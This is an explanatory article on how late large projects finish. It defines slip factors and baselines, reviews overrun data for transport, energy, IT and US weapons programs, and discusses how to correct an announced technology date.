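# How late large projects and research programs finish, and how to correct an announced technology date

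## How schedule slippage is defined and measured

Schedule slippage is how much later a project finishes than its planners said it would. Auditors, economists and psychologists have studied it in railways, weapons, spacecraft and software, and have found that large projects usually finish late. Their findings can help a listener decide what date to believe when the head of a company says that a new technology will arrive in three years.

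One way to correct an announced date is to check how earlier announced dates turned out and adjust the new one accordingly. This requires care, because two people can honestly measure the same late project and get very different numbers. Much of the research also concerns cost rather than time. The definitions apply to both, and Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, note that projects over budget typically run over schedule too. But a percentage cost overrun cannot simply be used as a percentage schedule overrun.

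### Baseline, overrun and slip factor

A baseline is the schedule that planners fix at a stated decision point, and lateness counts from it. Two measures follow:

slip factor = actual duration ÷ planned duration

schedule overrun = (slip factor − 1) × 100%

A project planned for four years that takes six has a delay of two years, a schedule overrun of 50%, and a slip factor of 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5. The slip factor makes it possible to compare short projects with long ones. For example, British Columbia joined Canada in 1871 on condition that a transcontinental railway would reach the west coast by 1881, but workers drove the last spike in 1885. The railway was four years late, twice the delay in the first example, but its slip factor was lower, at 14 ÷ 10 = 1.4.

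Studies use terms such as "overrun" inconsistently. Flyvbjerg and colleagues report a mean "cost overrun" of 1.8 for IT projects, meaning that costs averaged 1.8 times the estimate, which is an overrun of 80%.

### Where the counting starts and stops

In an invented example, promoters propose a rail line at the start of 2010 and say that trains will run by 2014. Parliament approves it in 2012 with a date of 2017. The builder signs a contract in 2014 and promises 2019. In 2018 the ministry sees that this will not happen and adopts a new schedule, which ends in 2020. The first trains run in 2020, and the full timetable starts in 2022.

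| Baseline | Counted from | Promised for | Planned years | Slip factor at first trains | Slip factor at full timetable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First proposal | 2010 | 2014 | 4 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Decision to build | 2012 | 2017 | 5 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Contract | 2014 | 2019 | 5 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Decision to build, with the 2018 schedule | 2012 | 2020 | 8 | 1.0 | 1.25 |

The ministry can say the line opened on time, while a critic can say it took three times as long as promised.

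Researchers have argued bitterly about which baseline to use. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, two critics of the best-known overrun statistics, prefer the contract and think that an earlier baseline inflates the result. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) reply in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* that the choice depends on the question. The contract is the right baseline for judging a builder, but judging whether a parliament or a board knew what it was approving requires the estimate it had at the time. That seems correct, and it means that a figure for lateness is of little use to a forecaster who doesn't know its baseline.

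The difference can be large. *Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects* (Cantarelli, Molin and colleagues, 2012) tracked the costs of 37 Dutch projects. Between the formal decision to build and the start of construction, estimates rose by 19.7% on average. From then until opening, costs fell by 4.5%. An analyst who measured only from the start of construction would conclude that Dutch projects come in slightly under budget. Before the decision, estimates had already risen by an average of 63.4% from the first figure. Governments also often commit informally well before the formal decision. In two cases, overruns were four to five times larger when measured from that informal commitment.

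A later baseline usually makes a project look less late because planners have corrected their estimate by then. But if the promised date stays the same, a later starting point raises the slip factor. Estimates from 1957 put completion of the Sydney Opera House in early 1963, and it opened in 1973. Counted in whole calendar years from 1957, the project took 16 years instead of the planned 6, a slip factor of about 2.7. Counted from the start of construction in 1959, the delay is still ten years, but the project took 14 years instead of 4, a slip factor of 3.5.

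The choice of finishing milestone matters as much. In 1969 the mayor of Montreal announced a stadium with a retractable roof for the 1976 Olympics. The stadium hosted the Games on schedule, but the roof was not in place until 1989. The slip factor is 1.0 if measured to the first event, but 20 ÷ 7, or nearly 2.9, if measured to the installation of the roof the mayor had announced.

Rebaselining, the step the ministry took in 2018, means replacing the original schedule with a later one, after which lateness may count from the new date. This can be reasonable when the customer has asked for twice as much, because the old date was set for a smaller project, but it can also hide delay. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, surveyed the managers of 180 major government IT projects in 2008. About 48% of such projects had a new baseline, according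 to GAO's *Information Technology*. The reasons managers gave most often were changes in requirements, objectives or scope (55%) and changes in funding (44%). According to the National Space Society's summary of an early GAO assessment of NASA, GAO warned that cost growth in some cases was considerably higher than the reported figure because it had come before the latest baseline. The practice continues, and GAO's 2026 report on NASA's major projects includes a separate table of approved rebaselines.

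### Medians, means and fat tails

A forecaster with many slip factors has to summarize them. For example, these ten invented slip factors have a median, or middle value, of 1.1 and a mean of 1.7: 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 2.0, 6.2. The typical project ran 10% over, while the average overrun was 70%. Most of that gap comes from a single project that took more than six times as long as planned. Without it, the mean drops to 1.2 and the median stays at 1.1.

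P50 is the ratio that half of past projects came in at or below, and P80 is the ratio that 80% came in at or below. In this list P50 is 1.1, the same as the median, and P80 is 1.4, since eight of the ten projects came in at or below it. Multiplying a promised three years by these ratios gives 3.3 and 4.2 years. If the worst project had taken twenty times its planned duration, neither P50 nor P80 would change, but the mean ratio would rise to about 3.1.

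A distribution of overruns has a fat tail when extreme overruns are far more common than under a bell curve. The IT projects that Flyvbjerg and colleagues collected are an example. Among the 4,677 projects with both an estimated and an actual cost, the median ratio of actual to estimated cost was 1.0, but the mean was 1.8. The highest ratio came from a small workflow job that was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000.

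For cost ratios above 2, the researchers fitted a power law, a curve in which the density falls as the ratio *x* raised to the power −2.3. Integrating that curve gives the chance that a project which has at least doubled its budget ends above *x* times the estimate:

P(ratio > *x*) = (*x* ÷ 2)^−1.3

By this formula, about 41% of those projects end above four times the estimate, and 5% above twenty times. Under a bell curve, the chances would shrink much faster as overruns grew. An exponent between 2 and 3 also means the mean is finite but the variance is not, so a standard deviation calculated from such records keeps jumping as new extreme overruns are added. Schedule overruns also followed a power law in the smaller set of projects that had schedule data.

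This shape also appears outside software. *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* (Eliasson, 2024) tracked Swedish roads and railways from their first appearance in the national plan until they were ready to build. The most common change in estimated cost was close to zero, and a minority of projects with very large increases accounted for most of the average change.

Statistics on lateness cover only completed projects. A cancelled project has no actual duration and therefore no slip factor, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues had to leave such projects out of their sample.

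### The inside view and the outside view

In *Intuitive Prediction* (1977, published as a paper in 1979), Kahneman and Tversky distinguished two ways of estimating how long a project will take, later called the inside view and the outside view. Planners who take the inside view study the project itself, break it into steps and add up the time. Those who take the outside view ask how long such projects usually take, without considering how this one might go wrong.

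The inside view tends to give dates that are too early, partly because many small risks combine into a large one. A building, for example, opens on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. If a project faces ten independent risks, each with a 10% chance of occurring, the probability of avoiding all of them is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. People do not notice this when they look down a list of small risks. Kahneman and Tversky argued that adding a margin for slippage does not help much, because the adjusted estimate stays too close to the original. They called the resulting underestimate the planning fallacy.

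*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells the standard illustration, which comes from Kahneman's own experience. Kahneman was on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, and its members estimated that the work would take between 18 and 30 months. When asked how similar groups had fared, the team's curriculum expert recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the rest had finished in less than seven years. He had not used this knowledge in his own estimate, though he had no reason to think this team was any better. The team carried on and finished eight years later, a slip factor of 3.2 against the longest estimate.

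Reference class forecasting applies the outside view by forecasting from the record of similar finished projects. This requires a record, but Kahneman and Tversky thought some problems were essentially unique, such as predicting the date of an effective cure for leukemia. As a partial solution, they suggested comparing percentage overruns. Development projects in different technologies may have little in common in their absolute costs, but their percentage overruns are easier to compare because they reflect how realistic the planners were. Slip factors are used rather than years for the same reason.

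### Why the dates come out too early

Optimism bias is the sincere tendency of planners to expect better outcomes than similar projects have had. The cleanest evidence comes from people with little to gain by giving a false date. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) telephoned 37 psychology students who were near the end of their honors theses and asked when they would hand them in. The average best guess was 34 days away, but the students who finished took 55 or 56 days on average. Only 30% met their own best guess, even though they knew their subject. Past experience does not correct the bias, apparently because people attribute each earlier delay to a special cause that they expect not to recur.

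Strategic misrepresentation is the deliberate understatement of a project's time or cost to win approval or money. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) traces it to incentives. A local government competing for state funds knows more about its tunnel than the state does, and it gains by making the tunnel look quick and cheap. The truth comes out only after the election, when digging has already begun. Premier Joe Cahill published a low budget for the Sydney Opera House and rushed construction before an election. According to a later premier, Cahill told his people to make so much progress that no successor could stop the project.

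Optimism and misrepresentation can work together, and an outsider can rarely tell them apart from the numbers because both produce a date that is too early. Flyvbjerg regards them as complementary, with misrepresentation explaining more when political and organizational pressure is high and optimism explaining more when it is low. This account is plausible, but it doesn't measure how much each cause contributes.

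Selection alone can also produce overruns, as Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) showed in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*. Suppose ten proposed projects would each take five years, and their planners' guesses scatter evenly around five. A board that funds the proposals with the shortest schedules will end up with projects scheduled for four years that take five, even though the guesses were unbiased as a group and nobody lied. A record of mostly late projects therefore doesn't prove bias or deceit. Selection cannot explain the students' delays, though, because nobody picked their theses for having short schedules. A similar selection may affect announced technology dates if the boldest ones get the most attention.

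### What a stated date can mean

A stated schedule of "three years" may be a target, a commitment or a forecast, and people seldom say which. A target is a date to aim for, and a manager may keep up the pace by setting one that the team will probably miss. A commitment is a date the speaker expects to be held to, so a prudent speaker includes extra time for problems. A median forecast is the date the project is as likely to beat as to miss.

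Suppose a team forecasts an even chance of finishing a project within four years. It might set itself a target of three years and promise its customer five and a half. If the work takes four and a half years, the slip factor is 1.5 against the target, about 1.1 against the forecast and 0.8 against the commitment. Using a correction based on missed targets to adjust a date that already includes a reserve would count the same delay twice.

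A "most likely" date is the most common finish date. When a few projects run extremely late, it usually falls before the median, so projects will miss even a well-judged "most likely" date more often than not. Most of the IT estimates that Flyvbjerg and colleagues collected were "most likely" figures with a contingency of at most 15%.

Whether a speaker intends a date as a best or worst case is also a poor guide to the chance of finishing by it. Buehler and colleagues asked the students for two more dates, one if everything went as well as possible and one if everything went as badly as possible. Eleven percent finished by the optimistic date and 49% by the pessimistic one, so the students' worst case was almost exactly a median forecast.

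## Slippage records for transport, power, building and software projects

Britain's Department for Transport adds a percentage to planners' estimates to offset optimism bias. It hired Oxford Global Projects, a consultancy whose database grew out of Flyvbjerg's research, to update the evidence behind those percentages. The resulting study, *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020), gives schedule overruns for finished projects, most of them outside Britain. Duration runs from approval of the full business case (the decision to build) to opening.

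| Project type | Projects | Share late | Mean overrun | Median overrun | P80 overrun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 133 | 6 in 10 | 28% | 20% | 61% |
| Roads | 340 | 7 in 10 | 20% | 11% | 57% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 54 | 6 in 10 | 17% | 4% | 40% |
| Buildings | 112 | 6 in 10 | 32% | 5% | 68% |
| IT | 1,318 | 5 in 10 | 28% | 0% | 58% |

The means leave out the top and bottom 5% of projects.

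The typical project slips only a little, and a minority of very late projects accounts for most of the delay. The median building planned for five years takes about five years and three months, but one in five takes more than 8.4 years. The median railway planned for five years takes six, and one in five takes more than eight. The split is sharpest in IT, where half of the projects finish on time or early but a fifth overrun their schedules by more than 58%. In all five project types, the mean overrun is well above the median, even though the consultants had removed the most extreme cases.

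British IT projects overran by much more. The 36 with schedule data had a median overrun of 51%, against 0% internationally, and a P80 of 140%. The sample is small, but about eight in ten of its projects were late. If the true share were half, as it is internationally, a random sample of 36 would contain that many late projects less than 1% of the time. The gap therefore probably comes from which projects entered the sample, or from how British agencies set their dates, rather than from chance. Correcting a three-year software schedule by the British median adds a year and a half, while the international median adds nothing.

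British IT projects overran their budgets by less than their schedules. Among the 171 with cost data, the median cost overrun was 0% and the mean was 9%.

### Dams, power stations and other energy projects

Large dams slip further than roads or bridges. *Should we build more large dams?* (Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2014) covers 245 dams in 65 countries, built between 1934 and 2007. Schedules were available for 239 of them, measured from approval by the main financiers and decision makers to full commercial operation. Eight in ten finished late. The median overrun was 27%, or 1.7 years, and the mean was 44%, or 2.3 years. The mean was lowest in North America, at 27%, compared with 83% in South Asia. The study found no sign that schedule estimates had improved over the decades.

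The median cost overrun for these dams was 27%, the same as the median schedule overrun. But the worst dams went much further over budget than over schedule, which raised the mean cost overrun to 96%, more than double the mean schedule overrun.

Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2019), in *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project*, a Canadian scheme, enlarged the set to 274 hydroelectric dams and compared dams with other kinds of power project. Their baseline is the decision to build, and their end point is the start of commercial operation.

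| Project type | Projects in sample | Share late | Mean schedule overrun | Mean cost overrun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 191 | 93% | 65% | 122% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 274 | 80% | 42% | 96% |
| Coal, oil, gas and diesel | 124 | 76% | 36% | 31% |
| Wind | 53 | 64% | 22% | 13% |
| Transmission lines | 50 | 12% | 8% | 8% |
| Solar | 39 | 22% | 0% | 1% |

The median schedule overrun was again 27% among the 249 dams with schedule data. This match gives some reassurance about the arithmetic, but it isn't independent confirmation, because the larger dataset was expanded from the earlier one.

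Project types rank similarly on cost and schedule overruns, but the two overruns differ in size. Nuclear plants and dams overran their budgets by a larger percentage than their schedules, while wind farms and fossil-fuel plants overran their schedules by more. Flyvbjerg and Budzier classed 10% of the dams as extreme on cost and 6% as extreme on schedule, and 2% were extreme on both. If the two kinds of overrun were unrelated, only 0.6% would be extreme on both. A very late dam is therefore more likely than others to have an extreme cost overrun, but about two-thirds of the very late dams did not have one.

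In a case from the same source, planners allowed for bad luck, but not nearly enough. Ontario Power Generation approved a 10-kilometer tunnel at Niagara in 2004, for completion in the fall of 2009. Its risk analysis gave the tunneling contract 36 weeks of spare time, which was supposed to provide 90% certainty. The tunnel entered service in March 2013, 42 months late, a delay about five times as long as the spare time.

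More recent projects have not done much better. *Maintaining capital discipline in the rush to net-zero energy systems* (Greig, Techau and colleagues, 2025) reports a mean slip factor of 1.51, measured from final investment decision to commercial operation, for 401 clean-energy and industrial projects completed between 1980 and 2023. The mean was 1.39 when nuclear plants were excluded, and also 1.39 for projects completed since 2000. Plants that make hydrogen by electrolysis overran their schedules the most, and solar farms the least. Without the nuclear plants, the mean cost overrun was 17%, against a schedule overrun of 39%, so using the cost figure to correct a date would give less than half of the average correction needed.

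Two of the four authors work for Oxford Global Projects and a third is Budzier, so this is not an independent check. The paper does cite separate work by Gumber and colleagues, who examined more than ten thousand renewable power projects and found delays that have worsened this century. Those findings are less encouraging than the solar figures alone.

A separate group led by the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool examined cost and time overruns during the construction of 401 electricity projects in 57 countries (Sovacool, Gilbert and Nugent 2014, *Risk, innovation, electricity infrastructure and construction cost overruns*). The match with the number in Greig and colleagues' study is a coincidence. *An international comparative assessment of construction cost overruns for electricity infrastructure*, a companion article, reports a mean cost overrun of 66.3%.

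Sovacool has since led a larger study at Boston University. According to the university, it covers 662 energy projects built in 83 countries between 1936 and 2024. The average project cost 40% more than expected and took almost two years longer than planned, and nuclear plants had the largest overruns in both cost and time (Balkan Green Energy News, 2025). The delay cannot be converted into a slip factor without the planned durations, because two extra years would triple the schedule of a one-year solar farm but add only a fifth to that of a ten-year reactor. Cost overruns jumped among projects delayed by more than 87.5%, Day reported in Air Quality News.

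Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner published a larger collection, with more than 16,000 projects, in *How Big Things Get Done* (2023). Their table of 25 project types covers only cost. Mean overruns range from 1% for solar power to 238% for nuclear waste storage, measured from the final business case. Friedemann's *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy* reproduces passages from the book that give a mean schedule overrun of 65% for nuclear plants, the same as in the Muskrat Falls report.

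Like other statistics on lateness, these records leave out cancelled projects, and Greig and colleagues acknowledge that theirs also exclude projects that never reached an investment decision. Flyvbjerg and Gardner describe Monju, a Japanese reactor that was under construction from 1986 to 1995 and was then shut down by a fire. The operator planned restarts for 2008, 2009 and 2013, but in 2016 the government closed the plant for good. A database of construction times can list Monju at nine years, but a database of times to full operation has to omit it because it never began full operation.

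### Software overruns and the power law

The claim that IT overruns follow a power law rests mainly on cost. Flyvbjerg and colleagues started the tail at a cost ratio of 2 because the fitted curve lay closest to the data above that point. They then tested whether the data departed from the curve by more than chance would allow. Two versions of the test gave p-values of 0.18 and 0.27, so neither rejected the power law. (A low p-value would have counted against it.)

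The main alternative to the power law is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the overrun follows a bell curve. Its tail is also long but eventually thins out faster. The same tests rejected it, with p-values of 0.02 and 0.03, and a direct comparison also favored the power law. The result held for projects of different sizes and types, and for government and company projects. The start of the tail is much less certain. Repeating the fit on resampled data gave starting ratios with a standard deviation of 1.2.

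Schedules have a thinner tail than costs. For the 962 projects with schedule data, the power law starts at a slip factor of 1.08, and its exponent is 3.3 rather than 2.3. Among projects that run more than 8% over schedule, this gives:

P(slip factor > *x*) = (*x* ÷ 1.08)^−2.3

About 24% of those projects take more than twice as long as planned, 10% more than three times as long, and 0.6% more than ten times. Of the projects that double their schedule, only 2.5% take more than ten times as long as planned, whereas the fitted curve for cost implies that 12% of projects that double their budget spend more than ten times the estimate. Because the schedule exponent is above 3, the variance is also finite, so averages from schedule records are steadier than averages from cost records.

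The formula agrees with the British transport study. If half of IT projects exceed a slip factor of 1.08, the formula gives 21% of all projects above 1.58, close to the 20% in the table above. Both samples draw on research by Flyvbjerg and Budzier and probably overlap, so the agreement shows only that the figures are consistent.

Older software studies were much smaller. Three that Flyvbjerg and colleagues list, with 32, 72 and 89 projects, found mean schedule overruns of 22% or 23%. A fourth, by Little, followed 106 projects at a single company and found that they took on average twice as long as estimated, with the worst close to 700% over. Little concluded that the schedule ratios were lognormal. A long tail is therefore well supported, but its exact shape is less so, at least for schedules. Uncertainty about the shape hardly affects a P80, but it matters when estimating the chance that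 a project will take ten times as long as planned.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues also propose a cause for the fat tail: many parts of a large IT system depend on one another, so trouble in one can spread. They simulated a project with 300 components, about half of which had no links to others, while one had links to 75. In each of 5,000 runs, a randomly chosen component went over budget and passed an overrun of the same size to everything connected to it. The project totals followed a power law with an exponent of 2.5. This shows that dependence between parts can produce a fat tail, but it is weak evidence that it does so in real projects, because the researchers chose to include the heavily connected components and let the first component overrun by as much as 280 times its budget.

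The sample also may not represent ordinary IT work. The researchers approached 367 firms, and 29 agreed to share data. About half of the projects came from those firms, some of them consultancies reporting on their clients' projects, and the rest from US agencies through freedom of information requests. Flyvbjerg and colleagues expect that organizations that keep good records and are willing to share them run their projects better than most. If so, the median overrun of zero is too low for IT projects in general.

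### Testing the "iron law"

In an essay for the Cato Institute, Flyvbjerg wrote that the "iron law" of megaprojects, usually defined as projects costing more than $1 billion, is "over budget, over time, over and over again". He estimated that about one in ten is on budget, one in ten is on schedule, and one in ten delivers the promised benefits. Multiplying these rates gives about one project in a thousand that meets all three goals.

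The multiplication is valid only if the three outcomes are independent. In Flyvbjerg and Gardner's later database of more than 16,000 projects, 8.5% met both their budget and their schedule, whereas two independent chances of one in ten would give 1%. This suggests that projects that keep to their budget also tend to keep to their schedule, or that more than one in ten are on time, and probably both.

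The 8.5% is more widely quoted as its complement, the 91.5% of projects that go over budget, over schedule or both. *Why do large projects go over budget?*, a strategy+business review of the book, calls that figure "staggering". The figure includes projects that finished on time but over budget, so it is not the share that finished late. In the British transport study, about 30% of rail projects kept to their budget and 40% to their schedule. The share that did both could be anything from zero to 30%, depending on the overlap. A joint success rate of 8.5% is therefore compatible with 40% of projects finishing on time.

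Direct counts don't support the general rule that one in ten projects finishes on time. The share is 7% for nuclear plants, about 20% for dams, 30% for roads, 40% for railways and half for IT projects, while most solar and transmission projects finish on time. Median delays are also modest, at 20% for rail, 11% for roads, and 5% or less for bridges and tunnels, buildings and IT. Most railways, roads, dams and reactors do run over time, but that description doesn't distinguish a project that is two months late from one that is ten years late.

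Flyvbjerg could reply that the slogan is about megaprojects, while these tables include smaller ones. The *International Major Infrastructure Projects Benchmarking Review* (2021) is a fairer test because every transport project in it cost more than US$500 million. Boston Consulting Group prepared it for the government of Victoria, Australia, using 379 completed projects in 14 countries outside Australia. Its baseline is the earliest public commitment, which is closer to a company's publicly announced date than the baselines in the other records here. About a third of the transport projects finished late, by 35% on average, and the average overrun across all transport projects was 12%. Among hospitals, schools and prisons, 30% finished late and the average overrun across all of them was 9%.

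Several choices make these numbers look better. A project generally counts as late only if it misses its date by more than six months. The overall average of 12% appears to leave out smaller delays, since it equals a third of 35%, as if every other project had finished exactly on schedule. Counting from an early announcement also lengthens the planned duration, which lowers the percentage. Finally, the consultants selected 566 projects but dropped 187 for lack of published information, and bad projects may be overrepresented among those 187. Even so, these choices would have to distort the results a great deal to raise the share of projects finishing on time from one in ten to two in three.

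### Disputes over the data

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui object to more than the baseline. They criticize a 2002 study of 258 transport projects by Flyvbjerg and others, which the present database grew out of. According to the 2018 reply by Flyvbjerg and colleagues, the critics called the study's findings "fake news" and accused the researchers of cherry-picking. They argued that the sample was unrepresentative, relied too much on other people's data, and should have included 383 projects. They also said that larger and more reliable studies already existed, and they dismissed the statistic that nine in ten projects go over budget.

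The argument is about cost, but it is also relevant to schedules, because the schedule figures come from the same database and the projects were collected in the same way.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues have the stronger argument about rival studies. The critics cited five studies of highways in individual US states, where the average project cost between about $1 million and $5 million, compared with $349 million in the 2002 sample. Two of the five deliberately selected projects with overruns, and all five measured overruns from the contract. One of the samples the critics described as larger had only 106 projects; they had mistaken the pool of 817 for the sample. In Love's own earlier work, which also counts against the critics, 55 of 58 Australian projects went over budget, even when measured from the contract.

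The reply is weaker on whether the sample is representative. Flyvbjerg and colleagues agree that it isn't, and had said so in 2002. They include every project with valid and reliable data, and they argue that this makes their overruns too low, since well-run projects keep better records and managers of bad ones have reasons to hide theirs. That is plausible, but notorious failures also attract auditors and public inquiries, which publish the figures researchers need, so the bias could run either way. They also defend the sample size by pointing out that the results are statistically significant. But significance tests only address chance, so a large sample chosen in a skewed way can still give a significant wrong answer.

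The critics offered no evidence of cherry-picking, according to the reply. Outsiders cannot easily verify this because many sources share their data only under confidentiality agreements. The best available check is to compare results as the database grew, and they mostly held, though they weakened somewhat. In the 2002 sample, 86% of projects went over budget, compared with seven or eight in ten for roads, railways, bridges and tunnels in the 2020 transport study.

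The Department for Transport also commissioned four outside academics to review the 2020 study. De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2021), in *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research*, judged the analysis rigorous on the whole and its recommendations plausible, but they could not replicate it, again because the data were confidential. They also warned that the sample consists mainly of large, complex projects and may not suit small ones.

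The reviewers' main statistical complaint was that the consultants used medians where they should have used means. They wanted the department to use means both to set its reserves and to compare project types. That makes sense for a department that pays for many projects and needs an accurate total. Someone forecasting a single date can still use the median and the P80.

The reviewers also questioned trimming the means, because extreme projects are part of the risk and removing them hides it. If the five most delayed of a hundred projects overran by 300% on average, they would add 15 percentage points to the ordinary mean. Trimming so few projects would hardly change the median or the P80, even if the consultants also trimmed the data before calculating those.

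Trimming may also help explain why two reports from the same database differ on rail. Flyvbjerg and Budzier reported a mean schedule overrun of 48% for rail in 2019, and the transport study reported 28% a year later. Trimming can't fully explain the difference, because the mean for roads is 20% in both reports, so the set of rail projects must have changed too. A forecaster should treat any single mean from these tables as rough.

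De Reyck and colleagues also noted that a small sample can hide a real difference. The transport study found no significant difference between British and foreign rail schedules, so it recommended pooling them. Its sample included eight British railways, whose mean overrun was 9%. The reviewers thought that British railways looked remarkably better than foreign ones and that Britain should use its own record once it has enough projects. They also asked for evidence that forecasts made by this method since 2004 had come true, which would test the method far better than arguments about sampling.

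The 2020 study also gives overruns from two stages before the full business case, the strategic outline case and then the outline case. These figures deserve more suspicion than the reviewers gave them. The medians are identical at all three stages, and only the tails differ. The consultants concluded that planning reduces the risk of disaster but doesn't improve the typical estimate, perhaps because planners stick to their first figure. But the P80 for schedules is exactly 17 points higher at the outline stage than at the full business case, and exactly 12 points higher at the strategic stage, for rail, roads, bridges and tunnels, buildings and train purchases. Separate samples are very unlikely to produce the same differences for all five types, so the consultants probably estimated one adjustment and added it to each.

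De Reyck and colleagues noticed that some values in the underlying spreadsheet matched to 13 decimal places. They also compared the constant medians with their own data on British rail costs, in which the median overrun rose from 40% at the first planning stage to 60% at the second. They called for further investigation. Until someone investigates, the figures measured from the decision to build are the ones to rely on, though they may understate how far a date will slip when a promoter announces it before that decision.

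## Slippage records for US weapons programs

Weapons resemble new technologies more closely than bridges do, because the Pentagon often approves a weapon before anyone has made all of its parts work. GAO also checks the promised dates every year. Its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment*, published in July 2026, covers 104 programs in which the Pentagon plans to invest more than $2.4 trillion.

Of these, 75 are major defense acquisition programs. A program generally qualifies as one if it will cost more than $1 billion to develop or more than $4.5 billion to buy. Another 23 are on a fast-track pathway, and six have not formally started.

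### How a weapon gets its baseline

A major program passes through up to three decision points. Milestone A starts work on unproven technologies, milestone B starts full development, and milestone C starts production, usually in small numbers. Most programs formally start at milestone B, though a few start at milestone A. The Pentagon sets a baseline for cost, schedule and performance early in development.

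This section counts a program as finished when it reaches initial operational capability (IOC), the point at which a weapon is available in its minimum useful form. By then, some units have typically received the weapon and can operate and maintain it. Full deployment can come years later. GAO calls the time from program start to IOC the cycle time.

An IOC date depends partly on when the service declares it. The Air Force declared IOC for its KC-46A refueling tanker in October 2024, but in 2026 Boeing had still not delivered all the equipment the program required, because of delays with the wing-mounted refueling pods.

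A program's official start date can also change. The Air Force began developing Sentinel, a nuclear missile, in September 2020. In January 2024 it reported to Congress a cost increase large enough to require a formal review. The program continued after the review, and officials now plan a new development start in December 2026. Measuring the program's duration from the new date would leave out more than six years.

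### GAO's findings in 2026

GAO's 2025 assessment is the natural comparison. Carson (2026), one of the GAO managers responsible for the series, summarizes the assessment's main results in *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment*.

| | 2025 assessment | 2026 assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Programs examined | 106 | 104 |
| Major programs | 79 | 75 |
| Fast-track programs | 20 | 23 |
| Average expected time to IOC | Almost 12 years | Just over 12 years |
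| Programs that moved IOC back by about a year or more | 6 | 2 |

The average had already risen by 18 months in GAO's 2025 assessment. But programs enter and leave the portfolio every year, so the average can change even if no individual program slips.

The 12-year figure is also a forecast. It appears to come from 17 major programs that have a public IOC date but have not reached it. Officials expect these programs to take an average of 149 months (12.4 years), compared with 132 months (11 years) for the 43 programs that have reached IOC. Slow programs stay unfinished for longer, so they are overrepresented in any snapshot of unfinished programs. The gap therefore doesn't show that programs are getting slower.

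Six programs have no new IOC date, mostly because of long delays, so they are missing from the forecast. If those six took 16 years on average, including them would raise the average from 12.4 years to about 13.4.

The 12-year figure is the average total time from program start to first capability, including the years that planners always expected to need. Army Times (2026) reports that new weapons are not arriving on time and then quotes this average, which could give the impression that they are 12 years behind schedule. If planners had expected to need nine years, the delay would be three years and the slip factor 1.33.

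The actual delays are smaller, though still substantial:

| Program | Delay to IOC |
|---|---|
| MQ-25, a refueling drone for aircraft carriers | 2.5 years |
| AARGM-ER, a missile for attacking air defenses | 26 months (July 2024 to September 2026) |
| MH-139A, a helicopter for guarding missile sites | At least 14 months |
| DDG 51 Flight III, a destroyer | About 3 years |
| Small Diameter Bomb II, on the F/A-18 fighter | More than 5 years |

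The causes of delay vary. Builders of the first MQ-25 test aircraft had trouble with wiring tests and qualifying parts. A software fault caused an AARGM-ER flight test to fail in February 2025. The MH-139A had finished its operational testing, but too few aircraft were available for pilots to switch from the old helicopter.

Delays can keep growing during construction, as they did for the Flight III destroyers. According to Navy estimates from June 2025, the 13 ships that follow the first Flight III destroyer were a combined 414 months late, up from 323 months in GAO's previous review. The average delay rose from about 25 to 32 months per ship, so in roughly a year of work the average ship came only about five months closer to delivery.

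### Delivery dates that do not move

Long IOC delays fell from six to two, but GAO expects more IOC delays because eight other programs pushed back earlier steps that lead to IOC, such as operational testing or the decision to start full-rate production. It therefore thinks the 12-year average will rise.

Suppose a missile needs 12 months of development testing, then 12 months of operational testing, then six months to equip the first unit. Development testing takes six months longer than planned, but officials keep the delivery date. They now have 12 months for 18 months of work. Unless they make up the time, the missile will arrive six months late, but the official delay will stay at zero until someone changes the date.

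An early delay does not have to affect the final date if the plan still has spare time. The Air Force's new nuclear cruise missile, the Long Range Standoff weapon, had made nine test flights in about 15 months by January 2026. It has 27 more to make in the roughly 20 months before operational testing starts in September 2027, so the testers would have to fly it more than twice as often as before. This may be possible, since the main obstacle was the poor condition of the old aircraft used in the tests. Officials have accepted a four-month delay to initial capability but still promise it by November 2030.

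Test failures delayed the decision on full-rate production of the Army's Precision Strike Missile by six months, but officials told GAO that they did not expect a similar delay to initial operational capability (IOC). The Navy's data showed a six-month delay to IOC for its Columbia class submarine, although the program estimated that the first boat was at least 18 months behind its contracted delivery date.

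A small delay can also lead to a larger one. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to 'struggle' with key weapons development timelines* describes a missile-warning satellite that was completed in January 2026, four months late. Its launch, originally due in late 2025, will now take place no earlier than October 2026 because the launch schedule is crowded.

Officials can also protect a date by reducing what they deliver. The Navy's new lightweight torpedo had slipped by more than five years, to March 2033. In August 2025 the Navy split it into two versions. The first is due by early 2031 and will have a more lethal warhead but keep the existing propulsion system. The second will have the new propulsion system, but its date isn't settled. The program now appears to be two years ahead of its previous schedule, but the version due in 2031 omits part of what the Navy originally promised.

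A forecaster should therefore check the intermediate steps before trusting an official delivery date. If testing has slipped by a year but the delivery date has not moved, it is safer to assume a year's delay unless officials can explain where they will make up the time.

### Delay as a share of the plan

Carson reports that 24 of the 30 major programs that had not yet reached initial operational capability in 2025 had postponed their date for it since their first full estimate. That is 80%, the same share as for large dams, even though these programs could still slip further.

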